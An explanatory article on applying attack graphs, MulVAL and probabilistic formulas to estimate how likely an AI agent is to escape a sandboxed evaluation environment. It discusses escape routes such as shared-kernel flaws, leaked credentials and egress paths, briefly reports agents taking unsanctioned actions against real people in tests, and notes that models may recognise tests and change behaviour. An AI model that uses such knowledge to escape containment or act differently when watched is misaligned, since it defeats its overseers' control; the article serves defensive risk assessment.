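# Using attack graphs to estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape containment

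## What containment means and what an attack graph shows

An attack graph is a formal model of the steps an attacker could take through a computer system to reach something the owner wants to protect. Security researchers have built these graphs since the 1990s, mostly for company and military networks and with human intruders in mind. The intruder can also be an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps. Companies and governments test agents in closed environments and need to know roughly how likely an agent is to escape. Escaping a closed environment is a lot like breaking into a closed network, so attack graphs are a natural starting point for that estimate.

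### Why evaluators put agents in closed environments

An agent that can run code can do damage with it, by accident or otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in 2025, explains that evaluators cannot easily predict which tools a model will need for a long task, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. Evaluators also cannot simply take the tools away, because testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack requires giving it something to attack.

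Testers run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated part of a larger evaluation environment. The environment consists of all the machines, networks, credentials and services the test uses. In AISI's software, the model runs outside the sandbox. A program, also outside, takes each command the model requests and runs it in the sandbox, which confines the command's effects.

An agent in a sandbox has an advantage over an ordinary intruder, who must first find a way to run code on the victim's machine. The agent can run code from the start because the test requires it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes that access as given and tests only whether the agent can get from the sandbox to the host machine.

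An AI agent is usually confined in a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the computer. It still shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls what every program may do. A virtual machine has its own kernel. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* explains that a flaw in the shared kernel can be enough to let a program out of a container, while a program in a virtual machine must first break through a hardware-enforced barrier. AISI recommends the stronger isolation of virtual machines for high-risk tests.

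Besides walls, the boundary includes network rules, credentials and the services that evaluators deliberately permit, such as a store of software packages. Network rules determine which machines the sandbox can exchange traffic with, and any route by which traffic can leave the environment is an egress path. Credentials are passwords, keys and access tokens. An agent that finds a key in a readable file may be able to use it to enter a system that has no flaw in its code. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn in *AI Sandboxes* that a credential or a link to a reachable service can carry actions beyond the simulated task, even when the task is harmless.

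An agent escapes when it reaches a system or network outside the boundary that its evaluators set, so the term has no meaning until they have set one. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 test runs at AISI took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* does not count this as a sandbox escape, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Marchand and colleagues put a container inside a virtual machine. Their benchmark counts leaving the container as an escape, even though the agent still cannot reach the evaluators' own computers.

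### The quantity to estimate

Containment comes in degrees, and the natural way to express the degree is as a probability. The escape probability is

P(escape | environment, agent, task, effort),

where the bar means "given". Leave out any of the conditions and the number stops referring to anything definite.

Effort is the least obvious of them. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, arrived at it by comparing security with reliability. Engineers define a machine's reliability as the probability that it runs for a stated time without failing. Time does not work for deliberate attacks, since a badly protected system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, hours, skill and experience. Security then becomes the probability that a system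 withstands an attack of a given effort. They left aside the question of how much effort attackers will put in over a year.

An AI agent's effort is easier to count than a burglar's or a spy's. It is the number of runs and the length of each in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Effort also strongly affects the chance of success. Marchand and colleagues found that each doubling of the computing budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Many of their runs cost around a dollar.

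The other conditions need the same care. "Agent" covers both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluators record the system version, the environment, the task, how they drew out the model's abilities, and the success criteria, because results can depend heavily on all of these.

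### Path, ability and inclination

An escape requires a way out, an agent that tries it and an agent good enough to get through. In symbols, with the same environment, agent, task and effort throughout:

P(escape) = P(a path exists) × P(the agent tries | a path exists) × P(the agent succeeds | a path exists and it tries).

Writers on AI risk make similar distinctions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates capabilities, the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, from propensities, the behaviours it tends to display in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds the deployment environment as a separate condition, because a system can do harm only where it has or can gain the access and opportunity to do so.

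Different evidence bears on each factor, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. In Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, a path always exists, because they put a known weakness into every task and checked that each task could be solved. The agent also has a reason to try, because its instructions tell it to escape. The success rate is therefore close to a pure measure of ability. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox in its 122 runs, so the absence of escapes is poor evidence that the sandbox had no way out.

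An agent may try to escape without malice. If its task is hard, it may look for a way round an obstacle simply because the obstacle is there. Inclination is also the hardest factor to measure because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes, some recent models can recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A cautious evaluator can avoid this problem by setting the middle factor to 1 and asking what would happen if the agent did try. After its incident, AISI similarly concluded that containment should hold whether or not the model decides to test the boundary.

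The distinction between luck within a run and uncertainty about the environment also matters when evaluators repeat a test. Suppose they put the chance of escape in a single run at 1%. If that figure reflects luck within the run, the chance of at least one escape in a hundred independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it instead reflects the evaluators' belief that there is a 1% chance the environment contains a hole that this agent would find every time, the chance of at least one escape is still 1% after a hundred runs.

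### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's security requirements forbid, and an exploit is a technique or program that takes advantage of one. Each publicly known vulnerability normally has a CVE, an entry in the shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the defender knows about, so no fix exists. A misconfiguration is a weakness in how someone set up a system rather than in its code, such as an administrative interface left open or a default password left unchanged.

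Privilege is the level of control a user or program has on a machine. A simple scale runs from none to ordinary user to root, which is full control. Attackers often gain a little privilege first and use it to get more. They also rarely stop at the first machine. Moving from one machine to the next is called lateral movement.

### Why flaws need to be looked at together

An attack might pass through three stages. In the first, the agent can run commands only in its sandbox. In the second, it can also run commands on an internal server. In the third, it has reached a system outside the boundary.

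Sandbox → internal server → outside system

The internal server has a flaw that lets anyone in the sandbox run commands on it with low privilege. On its own, this flaw is minor because the server holds nothing of value. The outside system accepts connections from the internal server without a password, which also looks harmless as long as only trusted staff use the server. Together, the two flaws let the agent escape by running commands on the internal server and connecting from there to the outside system. Fixing either flaw closes this path, but someone who inspects each machine and rates each flaw separately may reasonably decide to fix neither.

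*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), by Phillips and Swiler at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, addressed linked attacks, which can do more harm than the individual attacks that compose them. The scanning programs of the time checked each machine against a list of known problems and did not identify linked attacks. Fault trees, which engineers use to trace how small failures add up to large ones, could not represent an attacker who returns to an earlier machine with higher privilege and attacks in a new direction.

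Their alternative was a graph in which each node is a state of the attack, defined by which machines the attacker has reached, with what privilege, and what he has changed so far. An edge, or arrow, between two nodes is a single action. A program would build the graph from a library of attack templates, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. An analyst can use the profile to find which paths are open to a novice and which only to an expert, and can compare weaker and stronger AI agents in the same way.

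Each edge could also have a probability of success. If the steps are independent, the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a shortest-route algorithm, like those used on road maps, can find the most likely attack. Phillips and Swiler presented this as a design and had not yet generated a graph of realistic size. They credited the basic idea of an attack graph to their colleague Fred Cohen.

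### Automatic graphs and their explosive growth

*Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and colleagues, 2002) reports that red teams, specialists who attack a system with the owner's permission, drew attack graphs by hand, and that this became impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues replaced the drawing with model checking, a method engineers already used to find errors in computer chips. A model checker takes a formal description of a system and a property that should always hold, and searches for a way to violate that property.

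The full paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), defines an attack graph as a set of states, the possible transitions between them, the initial states, and the success states in which the intruder has reached his goal. A model checker tests whether the intruder can reach an unsafe state, such as having root privilege on the database server. An ordinary model checker stops at the first counterexample, which is one attack. Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to return every attack in the model, and proved that the resulting graph includes every such attack and contains no state irrelevant to the goal.

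Their first example had two target machines behind a firewall and four types of attack step. The model had 101 reachable states and took about 5 seconds. They then added two machines, four more attack steps and more vulnerabilities. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours. Most of that time was spent assembling the graph, and model checking took only five minutes. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) later tried the tool on a network of 10 machines with 5 vulnerabilities each and got 10 million edges, as they report in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*.

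These graphs can grow very quickly because each node describes the entire network at one moment, as a list of facts that are each true or false. With n facts there are up to 2ⁿ possible states, so adding one fact can double the number. If an attacker can take two unrelated steps in either order, the graph also contains two paths for what a human analyst would see as one attack. Ou and colleagues avoided this by making each node stand for a single fact, an approach they built on a network analyser called MulVAL.

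### What an estimate has to get right

If the graph for an evaluation environment is small enough to manage and every edge has a number, is the escape probability calculated from it reliable?

The accuracy of the estimate depends first on whether the graph includes every path. Sheyner and colleagues' proof covers every attack in the model, but the model doesn't include zero-days or forgotten passwords. Marchand and colleagues designed each task in their benchmark to have one way out, but discovered four unintended ones during development, two of them through default login credentials. A missing path can only make the estimate too low. Littlewood and colleagues also counted bribery and blackmail of staff as attacks on the system, but few network models include an edge for persuading a system administrator.

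The numbers on the steps may also be wrong. Phillips and Swiler suggested getting them from expert opinion, records of past attacks and experiments, but doubted that the results would be accurate enough to justify looking only at the most likely path. Sheyner and colleagues calculated a 0.2 probability that an intruder would succeed undetected, but they had assigned the underlying detection rates arbitrarily. For AI agents, the numbers also go out of date quickly. None of the models that Marchand and colleagues first tested solved any of the hardest tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview, released within two months of publication, saturated the benchmark, though with a token budget 40 times as large.

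Finally, the steps may not be independent. Phillips and Swiler already noted that an attacker who can get into one user's account can probably get into another's. An agent uses the same model at every step, so whatever makes it good at one is likely to help with the next. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of two steps. If it must complete both to escape, its chance is 1% if the steps are independent but 10% if a single skill decides both, so assuming independence can underestimate the risk. If the steps are instead alternative ways out, assuming independence can overestimate the risk, because the agent's chance of getting through at least one is 19% if they are independent but only 10% if the same skill decides both.

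## How MulVAL finds attack paths

Researchers have to build an attack graph before they can assign probabilities to it, and any path they miss is left out of every later calculation. They most often build the graph with MulVAL, an open-source program whose name is short for "multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis". Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel introduced it at Princeton University in *MulVAL* (2005). *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) found 938 academic publications that mention it.

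MulVAL automatically traces how flaws on different machines combine, a task system administrators otherwise do in their heads. Each step is easy, but a network with hundreds of machines has too many combinations for a person to check.

### The facts that go in

MulVAL takes its inputs in Datalog, a simple logic language popular in database research. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. A fact is a name followed by some arguments, for example:

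`hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)`

This fact means that machines on the internet can send traffic to port 80 of the web server. A port is a numbered channel on which a program listens, and "tcp" is the protocol, or format, of the traffic. A rule is a statement that one fact is true if certain others are.

MulVAL gets its facts from several sources. A scanner on each machine tests for known flaws, using definitions that the security community publishes in a standard format. It also reports how the machine is set up, including which programs listen on which ports and with what privilege. A public vulnerability database lists the effect of each flaw, such as giving the attacker more privilege, crashing a program, exposing data or letting the attacker alter data. The database also distinguishes remote flaws, which an attacker can use over the network, from local ones, which require some access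 to the machine first.

The reachability facts list which machine can reach which, and on what port. They record only the combined effect of firewalls, routers and switches. Other facts link people to their accounts and mark some people as malicious. Ou's doctoral dissertation, *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis* (2005), describes MulVAL in more detail and also marks users who are careless about security.

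The last input is a policy, in which the administrator lists who may do what with which data. The policy forbids everything else. In an evaluation environment, the boundary that the evaluators set would serve as this policy.

### The rules

The 2005 version has 24 rules, which describe general kinds of attack. The details of individual flaws are in the facts, so when someone discovers a new flaw, the scanner and the database add a few lines of data and the rules don't need to change.

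One of the shortest rules covers movement from machine to machine:

```
netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(P, H1, Priv),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port)
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and words that start with a capital letter are variables. If a person P can run code on machine H1, and the network lets H1 reach machine H2, then P can send traffic to H2.

Another rule covers attacks on programs that listen to the network. In words:

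- **The attacker can run code on a machine with a certain privilege if**
  - a program on the machine has a remote flaw that gives attackers more privilege,
  - the program runs with that privilege and listens on some port, and
  - the attacker can send traffic to that port.

Each rule's conclusion can satisfy a condition of the other. An attacker who runs code on one machine gains access to the next, and that access may allow the attacker to run code there.

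Some of MulVAL's rules describe attacks that don't need a flaw. One covers a file-sharing system that trusts whole machines, so an intruder who controls a trusted machine may be able to read or change files on the server. Ou and colleagues included this rule because administrators told them that the system, working as designed, had contributed to many intrusions. Evaluators have to consider the same kind of trust when they connect a sandbox to a permitted service.

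MulVAL passes the facts and rules to an existing logic engine called XSB, which works backwards from a question and stores each answer it finds. The result is the same as if it applied every rule to the known facts, added whatever followed, and repeated until nothing new followed. Rules can be circular. For example, an attacker who controls a machine can change its files, and an attacker who can change its files can plant a program that gives him control. Storing answers keeps XSB from looping forever on such rules. Ou notes that a standard Prolog system, which does not store its answers, may never finish.

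MulVAL lists every privilege the attacker can gain according to the facts and rules. It then compares the attacker's access to data with the policy and reports any access the policy does not allow. An administrator can also skip the policy and ask directly, for example, whether an outsider can get root on any machine.

### An example, step by step

The 2005 paper uses an example network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. One firewall sits between the internet and the web server, and a second sits between the web server and the other two machines. Outsiders can reach only the web server, which can reach the file server because it needs files stored there. The workstation holds a confidential project plan and runs programs stored on the file server.

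Ou and colleagues suppose that the scanner has found a remote flaw in the web server's software and another in the file server's. MulVAL then derives the following facts, each from earlier ones:

1. The attacker can send traffic to the web server, because he is on the internet and the firewall allows it.
2. He can run code on the web server with low privilege, because of the flaw there.
3. He can send traffic to the file server, because the web server can.
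4. He can run code on the file server as root, because of the second flaw.
5. He can change the programs stored on the file server.
6. He can therefore change programs that the workstation uses.
7. He can run code on the workstation, because sooner or later an innocent user will start one of the altered programs.
8. He can read the project plan.

The policy lets only ordinary users and administrators read the plan, so MulVAL reports the attacker's ability to read it as a violation. It reports two more because the attacker can also alter the plan and the organisation's web pages. Ou and colleagues then changed the model by moving the web pages onto the web server and blocking traffic from that server to the internal machines. When they ran MulVAL again, it found no violations.

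They also tried the program on the administrators' own machines in a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found three local flaws in the workstations' kernel and one remote flaw in a software library. Only the remote flaw led to a violation, because everyone with an account on those machines was trusted. The administrators fixed the library but left the kernels alone, since updating them would have meant restarting machines that people were using.

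For an AI agent, that advice would be wrong, because the agent starts with the access that a local flaw requires. If its sandbox is a container, a local flaw in the kernel may be the most important flaw in the environment. The same rules can handle this case, but only if the facts include the attacker's correct starting point.

### AND nodes and OR nodes

The original MulVAL could print attack paths only one at a time. A real network with 20 machines had far too many paths to print. In 2006, Ou and colleagues therefore combined all the derivations into one graph, which they called a logical attack graph.

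A logical attack graph has three kinds of nodes. An input fact, such as a flaw or a firewall setting, has nothing below it. A derived fact, such as "the attacker controls the file server", is an OR node because it is true if any derivation below it works. Each derivation is an AND node that represents one use of a rule and works only if all of the rule's conditions are true.

The 2006 paper shows why both kinds are necessary. It adds a misconfiguration to the example network, a file server that lets the web server write to the folder of shared programs. An attacker who has taken over the web server now has two ways to change those programs:

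```
Attacker can change the shared programs                   OR
|
|-- by taking over the file server                        AND
|      attacker controls the file server
|      root can write to the folder
|
|-- through the file-sharing service                      AND
       attacker controls the web server
       web server can reach the file-sharing service
       file server lets the web server write to the folder
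```

Fixing the flaw in the file server removes the first way but not the second, so the attacker still gets the project plan. An administrator can see this from the graph, because removing any one condition blocks an AND node, but an OR node stays open until everything below it is blocked.

Both ways also begin with control of the web server. The graph contains that fact once and links it to both, which shows that the two ways can fail together. A probability calculation that treats them as independent would ignore this connection.

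Attack graphs can also contain loops. If controlling a machine lets an attacker change its files, and changing its files lets him control it, the graph has arrows in both directions. Some of these arrows are useless because they only explain a fact by assuming it. Others belong to real attacks, so an algorithm that deletes every backward arrow can delete a real attack path. Ou and colleagues described a test for useless arrows but left its implementation for future work. Loops make it harder to calculate the probability of an attack, but not to determine whether the attack is possible.

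### Why the graph stays small

A logical attack graph has one node for each fact, so it grows with the number of facts, whereas a model-checking graph grows with the number of their combinations. The larger of Sheyner and colleagues' examples has 229 facts and therefore 2²²⁹ possible combinations.

Ou and colleagues also proved that the graph's size is at most proportional to N², where N is the number of machines in the network, so doubling the number of machines can make it about four times as large. MulVAL's work depends on how many ways a rule's variables can be filled in. The rule for moving between machines, quoted above, has two variables that stand for machines, and no other rule requires more work. There are N² ways to choose the two machines, so the number of derivations is at most proportional to N². Each derivation adds one AND node and a limited number of arrows, so the same limit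 applies to the whole graph.

Building the graph takes time proportional to N² if the program can look up an existing node in constant time. The 2006 program used a slower lookup table, which raised the theoretical time to N² log N.

The measured times are in line with this. In the 2005 tests, which timed the reasoning but not the drawing of graphs, MulVAL took 0.22 seconds for 200 machines, 3.85 seconds for 1,000 and 15.8 seconds for 2,000. Going from 1,000 machines to 2,000 therefore took about four times as long. Scanning was much slower, at 236 seconds for one typical machine, but all the machines can run their scans at once. Ou and colleagues tried this on 33 computers around the world and stopped the test after 15 minutes, by which time 29 had replied.

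In 2006 they generated complete graphs for simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines on an ordinary PC with 1 GB of memory. The hardest case was a network in which every machine could reach every other. The time grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of machines, and the largest graph nearly filled the memory. The easiest was a star-shaped network, in which all traffic passed through a central machine. The only attack went through the centre to the target, so the number of derived facts stayed the same however many machines they added. The number of flaws on each machine, which they varied from 1 to 100, made less difference as the network grew.

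They also compared MulVAL directly with Sheyner's tool, which took about 15 minutes on a network of only 10 machines. Sheyner's tool ran on an older computer with a quarter of the memory, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the slower computer does not explain why the tool's running time grew exponentially.

All the large networks in these tests were artificial, with the same few kinds of machine repeated many times. Real networks are messier, and someone has to collect the facts about them. For an evaluation environment with a few dozen machines, the computation would be easy, but describing the environment correctly would be hard.

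### An attacker who never loses anything

MulVAL is fast partly because it assumes monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a privilege he has gained and that no step makes a later one harder. Ammann and colleagues proposed this assumption for attack graphs in 2002. Under it, a fact stays true once MulVAL has derived it, so the order of unrelated steps doesn't matter, and the program never has to backtrack to check whether a different earlier step would have changed the result.

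Real attacks can break the assumption. Ou gives the example of an attacker who crashes a file server and then cannot plant a program on it. An attack on one web server may also set off an alarm that leads the defenders to block the attacker's other routes. MulVAL cannot represent either case exactly, because Datalog cannot make a true fact false. Model checking can represent both, but it takes much longer.

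Ou cautiously assumes that the attacker avoids the harmful step. If the attacker has to crash the server to plant the program, MulVAL will report an attack that cannot happen. That is the safer kind of mistake for a defender looking for weaknesses, but it will make an estimate of the escape probability too high.

Tayouri and colleagues note that monotonicity also makes an attacker's resources hard to model, because the attacker uses them up. An AI agent has a limited number of tokens, and any it uses on a dead end are unavailable for its next attempt. A logical attack graph treats a two-step path and a twenty-step path as equally possible, even if the agent would run out of tokens before the twentieth step.

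### Adding invented flaws

A scanner can report only known flaws, and others may be discovered later. MulVAL partly addresses this with hypothetical analysis. The administrator adds an invented flaw to the facts and reruns the analysis to see whether the attacker can now do something the policy forbids.

Ou tried this on the example network. He removed both real flaws, and MulVAL found no violation. He then had the program try hypothetical flaws, and one in the web server's software was enough to expose the project plan. The attacker did not need a second flaw, because the file server in this version of the example let the web server write to the shared folder. A defender who looked only at known flaws would have thought the network safe.

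MulVAL can test a hypothetical flaw in each program in turn, or in every pair of programs, so the administrator does not have to guess where a flaw will be. If no pair leads to a violation, the network can withstand any two new flaws of the kinds MulVAL's rules cover. A hypothetical flaw can affect a program on every machine that runs it, which is realistic because identical copies of a program share their flaws. The administrator can also assume that the attacker already controls a particular machine, which is close to the starting point of a test in which an agent has a sandbox to itself.

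The analysis time rises quickly with the number of invented flaws. With 20 different programs, there are 20 ways to choose one program to have a flaw, 190 ways to choose two and 1,140 ways to choose three. For 1,000 machines and 20 programs, the analysis took 12 seconds with one invented flaw and 273 seconds with two. Ou and colleagues considered these times acceptable because an administrator can run the analysis in advance.

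Hypothetical analysis shows what would follow from an unknown flaw, but not how likely the flaw is to exist or how likely an attacker is to find it.

### What the facts and rules leave out

Ou argues that MulVAL's analysis is sound and complete, meaning that it derives everything that follows from its facts and rules and nothing else. Its results can still be wrong about the real network if those facts or rules are inaccurate. Ou wrote that the accuracy of the rules still needed study with real data.

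Some rules are deliberately too pessimistic. MulVAL assumes that an attacker with root on a machine will get the passwords or keys of everyone who has an account there. It also assumes that an attacker can get the password of any user the administrator has marked as careless. Ou accepted the resulting false alarms to keep the rules simple, and left it to the administrator to judge whether an attack is realistic.

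Missing facts are more dangerous because they cause no alarm. Marchand and colleagues' benchmark had unintended ways out through default login credentials. MulVAL could represent such a weakness if someone marked the account's owner as careless, but anyone who knew to do that would probably have changed the password instead.

MulVAL can also miss whole types of flaw. The 2005 version could handle 169 (84%) of the 202 known flaws that had standard definitions for Red Hat Linux. The others exposed or altered data, and MulVAL had no rules for them because the vulnerability database did not specify which data. This is a serious gap when the attacker is an AI agent, since the exposed data might include a password or an access token.

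The description of the network is simplified too. It records which machines can communicate but not which parts of the network their traffic passes through, so MulVAL cannot determine whether an intruder could eavesdrop. It also does not cover spoofing, in which one machine pretends to be another. In *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols and Modern IT Networks*, Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019) added rules for eavesdropping, spoofing, wireless links and industrial equipment, and tried them on a small test network of office and industrial machines.

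Many other researchers have added rules to MulVAL. Of the 938 publications that Tayouri and colleagues found, 38 extended MulVAL, and 21 of those contained new attack rules. To see how much all the published rules cover together, Tayouri and colleagues compared them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, grouped by the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's aim | Techniques in the catalogue | Techniques that MulVAL rules cover |
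|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 9 | 5 |
| Running code | 10 | 5 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 7 |
| Gaining privilege | 12 | 4 |
| Moving to other machines | 9 | 3 |
| Taking data out | 9 | 3 |
| Disrupting or destroying systems | 13 | 4 |
| Collecting data | 17 | 3 |
| Exploring the network | 25 | 3 |
| Keeping access | 18 | 2 |
| Avoiding detection | 37 | 3 |
| Communicating with compromised machines | 16 | 0 |
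| Researching the target in advance | 10 | 0 |
| Preparing tools and infrastructure | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **205** | **42** |

The rules cover about 20% of the techniques. The share rises to 34% if each technique counts once for every known group of attackers that uses it, because the rules cover popular techniques better. But Tayouri and colleagues counted a technique as covered if the rules expressed even one way of carrying it out, and most techniques have several. They concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk. Their survey only includes papers up to 2021, so it misses any later rules.

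Some of these gaps matter more for containment than others. An agent in a sandbox is already inside, so it has little need to research its target in advance or prepare infrastructure. The gap in techniques for communicating with compromised machines is more worrying, because those techniques get traffic past a network's defences, which an agent looking for an egress path also needs to do.

Some of the added rules are closer to what evaluators need. Several papers extend MulVAL to cloud computing, with rules that cover flaws in virtualisation software and the risks of virtual machines with different owners sharing one physical computer. Another paper adds rules for attacks on machine-learning systems, which the catalogue did not yet include. An evaluator who wanted to use all of these rules would first have to reconcile them. Tayouri and colleagues found duplicate rules and no common vocabulary.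 For example, "user" means an account on a machine in some papers and a person in others.

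## How an attack graph is turned into a probability

MulVAL's graph shows which attacks are possible, but not how hard each flaw is to exploit. To get a probability from the graph, researchers first give each attack step a step probability, the chance that the step succeeds once its preconditions hold. They then work through the graph from the attacker's starting point and calculate a cumulative probability for each node, the chance that the attacker reaches it by any path.

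### The formulas

Wang, Islam and colleagues (2008) set out the calculation in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*. Their graphs have two kinds of node, exploits and conditions. An exploit is an attack step and works like an AND node in MulVAL. A condition is a fact about the network or the attacker, such as the attacker's control of a server. A condition that exploits can bring about works like an OR node.

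An exploit requires all of its conditions, so their probabilities multiply:

P(e) = p(e) × P(c₁) × P(c₂) × … × P(cₙ)

- e is the exploit, and c₁ to cₙ are the conditions it needs.
- p(e) is the step probability of e.
- P(e) and P(c₁) to P(cₙ) are cumulative probabilities.

If several exploits lead to the same condition, the attacker misses it only when all of them fail:

P(c) = 1 − (1 − P(e₁)) × (1 − P(e₂)) × … × (1 − P(eₘ))

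Here c is the condition, and e₁ to eₘ are the exploits that lead to it. A condition that holds from the start, such as the attacker's control of his own machine, has P(c) = 1.

Wang and colleagues apply the formulas to a small network with a file server and a database server. An attacker can get into either server by exploiting a flaw in its file-transfer service (probability 0.8) and then logging in remotely (0.9), so the chance of success by this route is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The file server also has a second flaw that is harder to exploit (0.1). The attacker fails to get into the file server only if both routes fail, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.748.

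The attacker can attack the database server directly, with a 0.72 chance of success, or from the file server, with a chance of 0.748 × 0.72 = 0.539. His chance of getting in by at least one of these routes is 1 − 0.28 × 0.461 = 0.871. To gain root, he must then exploit one more flaw, which has a 0.1 chance of success, so his overall chance is 0.087. An administrator gets this one number instead of eight separate ones that are hard to relate.

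### The NIST example

Singhal and Ou (2011) use MulVAL to build the graph for a larger example in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The example network has a web server, a group of employees' workstations and a database server with sensitive data. Outsiders can connect only to the web server, but employees can browse the internet. The web server and the workstations can both connect to the database server.

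| Attack step | Step probability |
|---|---|
| Exploiting the flaw in the web server | 0.2 |
| Exploiting the flaw in the database server | 0.6 |
| Exploiting the browser flaw on a workstation | 0.9 |
| An employee visits a malicious website | 0.8 |
| An employee visits the company's website after the attacker has taken it over | 0.5 |

For the three software flaws, Singhal and Ou convert a difficulty rating into a probability. The rating comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scheme for rating the severity of flaws. The administrator has to supply the probabilities for employees' behaviour, perhaps through a questionnaire.

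The first calculation leaves out the workstations. The attacker then has to go through the web server to reach the database server, and his chance of controlling the database server is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The flaw on the database server has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, but it adds little risk because it is hard to reach.

The attacker can also reach the database server through the workstations. An employee may open a malicious page on the attacker's own site, with a probability of 0.8, or on the company's site, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. Exploiting the browser flaw then works with a probability of 0.9, so the chance that the attacker controls a workstation is 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.74. Adding this route raises his chance of controlling the database server from 0.12 to 0.47.

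Singhal and Ou then compare four changes an administrator could make:

| Change | Web server | Workstations | Database server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Fix the web server | 0 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Fix the workstations | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Fix the database server | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Block traffic from the workstations to the database server | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

*Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives a probability of 0.74 for the workstations after the web server is fixed. The correct figure is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which appears in the same table.

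The web server is the only machine that outsiders can connect to, but fixing it barely protects the database. Fixing the workstations helps much more. Blocking their traffic to the database server protects the database equally well but leaves the workstations at risk. Fixing the database server removes its only known flaw but means taking it out of service for a while. The zeros in the table don't include the risk from unknown flaws.

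### Paths that share a step

Wang and colleagues' formulas assume that different exploits succeed or fail independently. Even if the individual steps are independent, two paths that begin with the same step are not. Homer and colleagues give an example in which an attacker must first complete one step, after which any of five further steps will get him to his goal. Each step has a probability of 0.5. The correct answer is

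0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48.

The simple formulas instead give each of the five paths a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and combine them as if they were separate:

1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76.

This cannot be right, because all five paths start with the same step, and the attacker fails at it half the time. The formulas count that step as five separate attempts, one for each path. Homer and colleagues found that paths to the same target in graphs of real networks were rarely independent and often shared exploits.

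They correct the error by treating the possible outcomes of the shared step separately. In the NIST example, the web server is the shared node. It gives the attacker a direct connection to the database server and also helps him take over workstations. There are two cases:

- **The attacker controls the web server (probability 0.2).** He can certainly connect to the database server.
- **He does not control it (probability 0.8).** He needs a workstation, and his chance of getting one is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

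The attacker's overall chance of being able to connect is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.776. Multiplying by 0.6 for the flaw in the database server gives 0.466, which is rounded to 0.47 in the table. The simple formulas would have given 0.474, so in this network their error is too small to change the rounded figure.

The general formula is

Pr(N) = Σ Pr(D) × Pr(n₁ | D) × Pr(n₂ | D) × … × Pr(nₖ | D).

N is a set of nodes, n₁ to nₖ, whose joint probability is needed. D is a set of shared nodes that accounts for all the dependence between the nodes in N. The sum covers every combination of true and false for the nodes in D. Once the values in D are fixed, the nodes in N are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied.

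Ten shared nodes can have 1,024 combinations, and 20 can have over a million. Homer and colleagues store intermediate results and skip impossible combinations to reduce the work, but the calculation time can still grow exponentially in the worst case. They tested the method on artificial networks in which each node stood for a group of similar machines. With 10 groups in each part of the network, the calculation took 2 or 3 seconds. With 100 groups, it took 1 minute 38 seconds when the deepest attack crossed one boundary between parts of the network, and 46 minutes 36 seconds when it crossed three.

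### Cycles

The simple formulas also fail on cycles, or loops, which MulVAL's graphs can contain. The NIST example has a cycle because an attacker who controls the web server can use it to take over a workstation, and can also attack the web server from a workstation.

Suppose an attacker can break into machine A or machine B directly, each with probability 0.5, and can move from either to the other with probability 0.5. The attacker can reach A directly or through B, so the chance of reaching it is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.625. But if a program repeatedly feeds each machine's cumulative probability into the formula for the other until the values stop changing, it gets 0.667. The extra 0.042 comes from counting routes that start at A, move to B and return to A.

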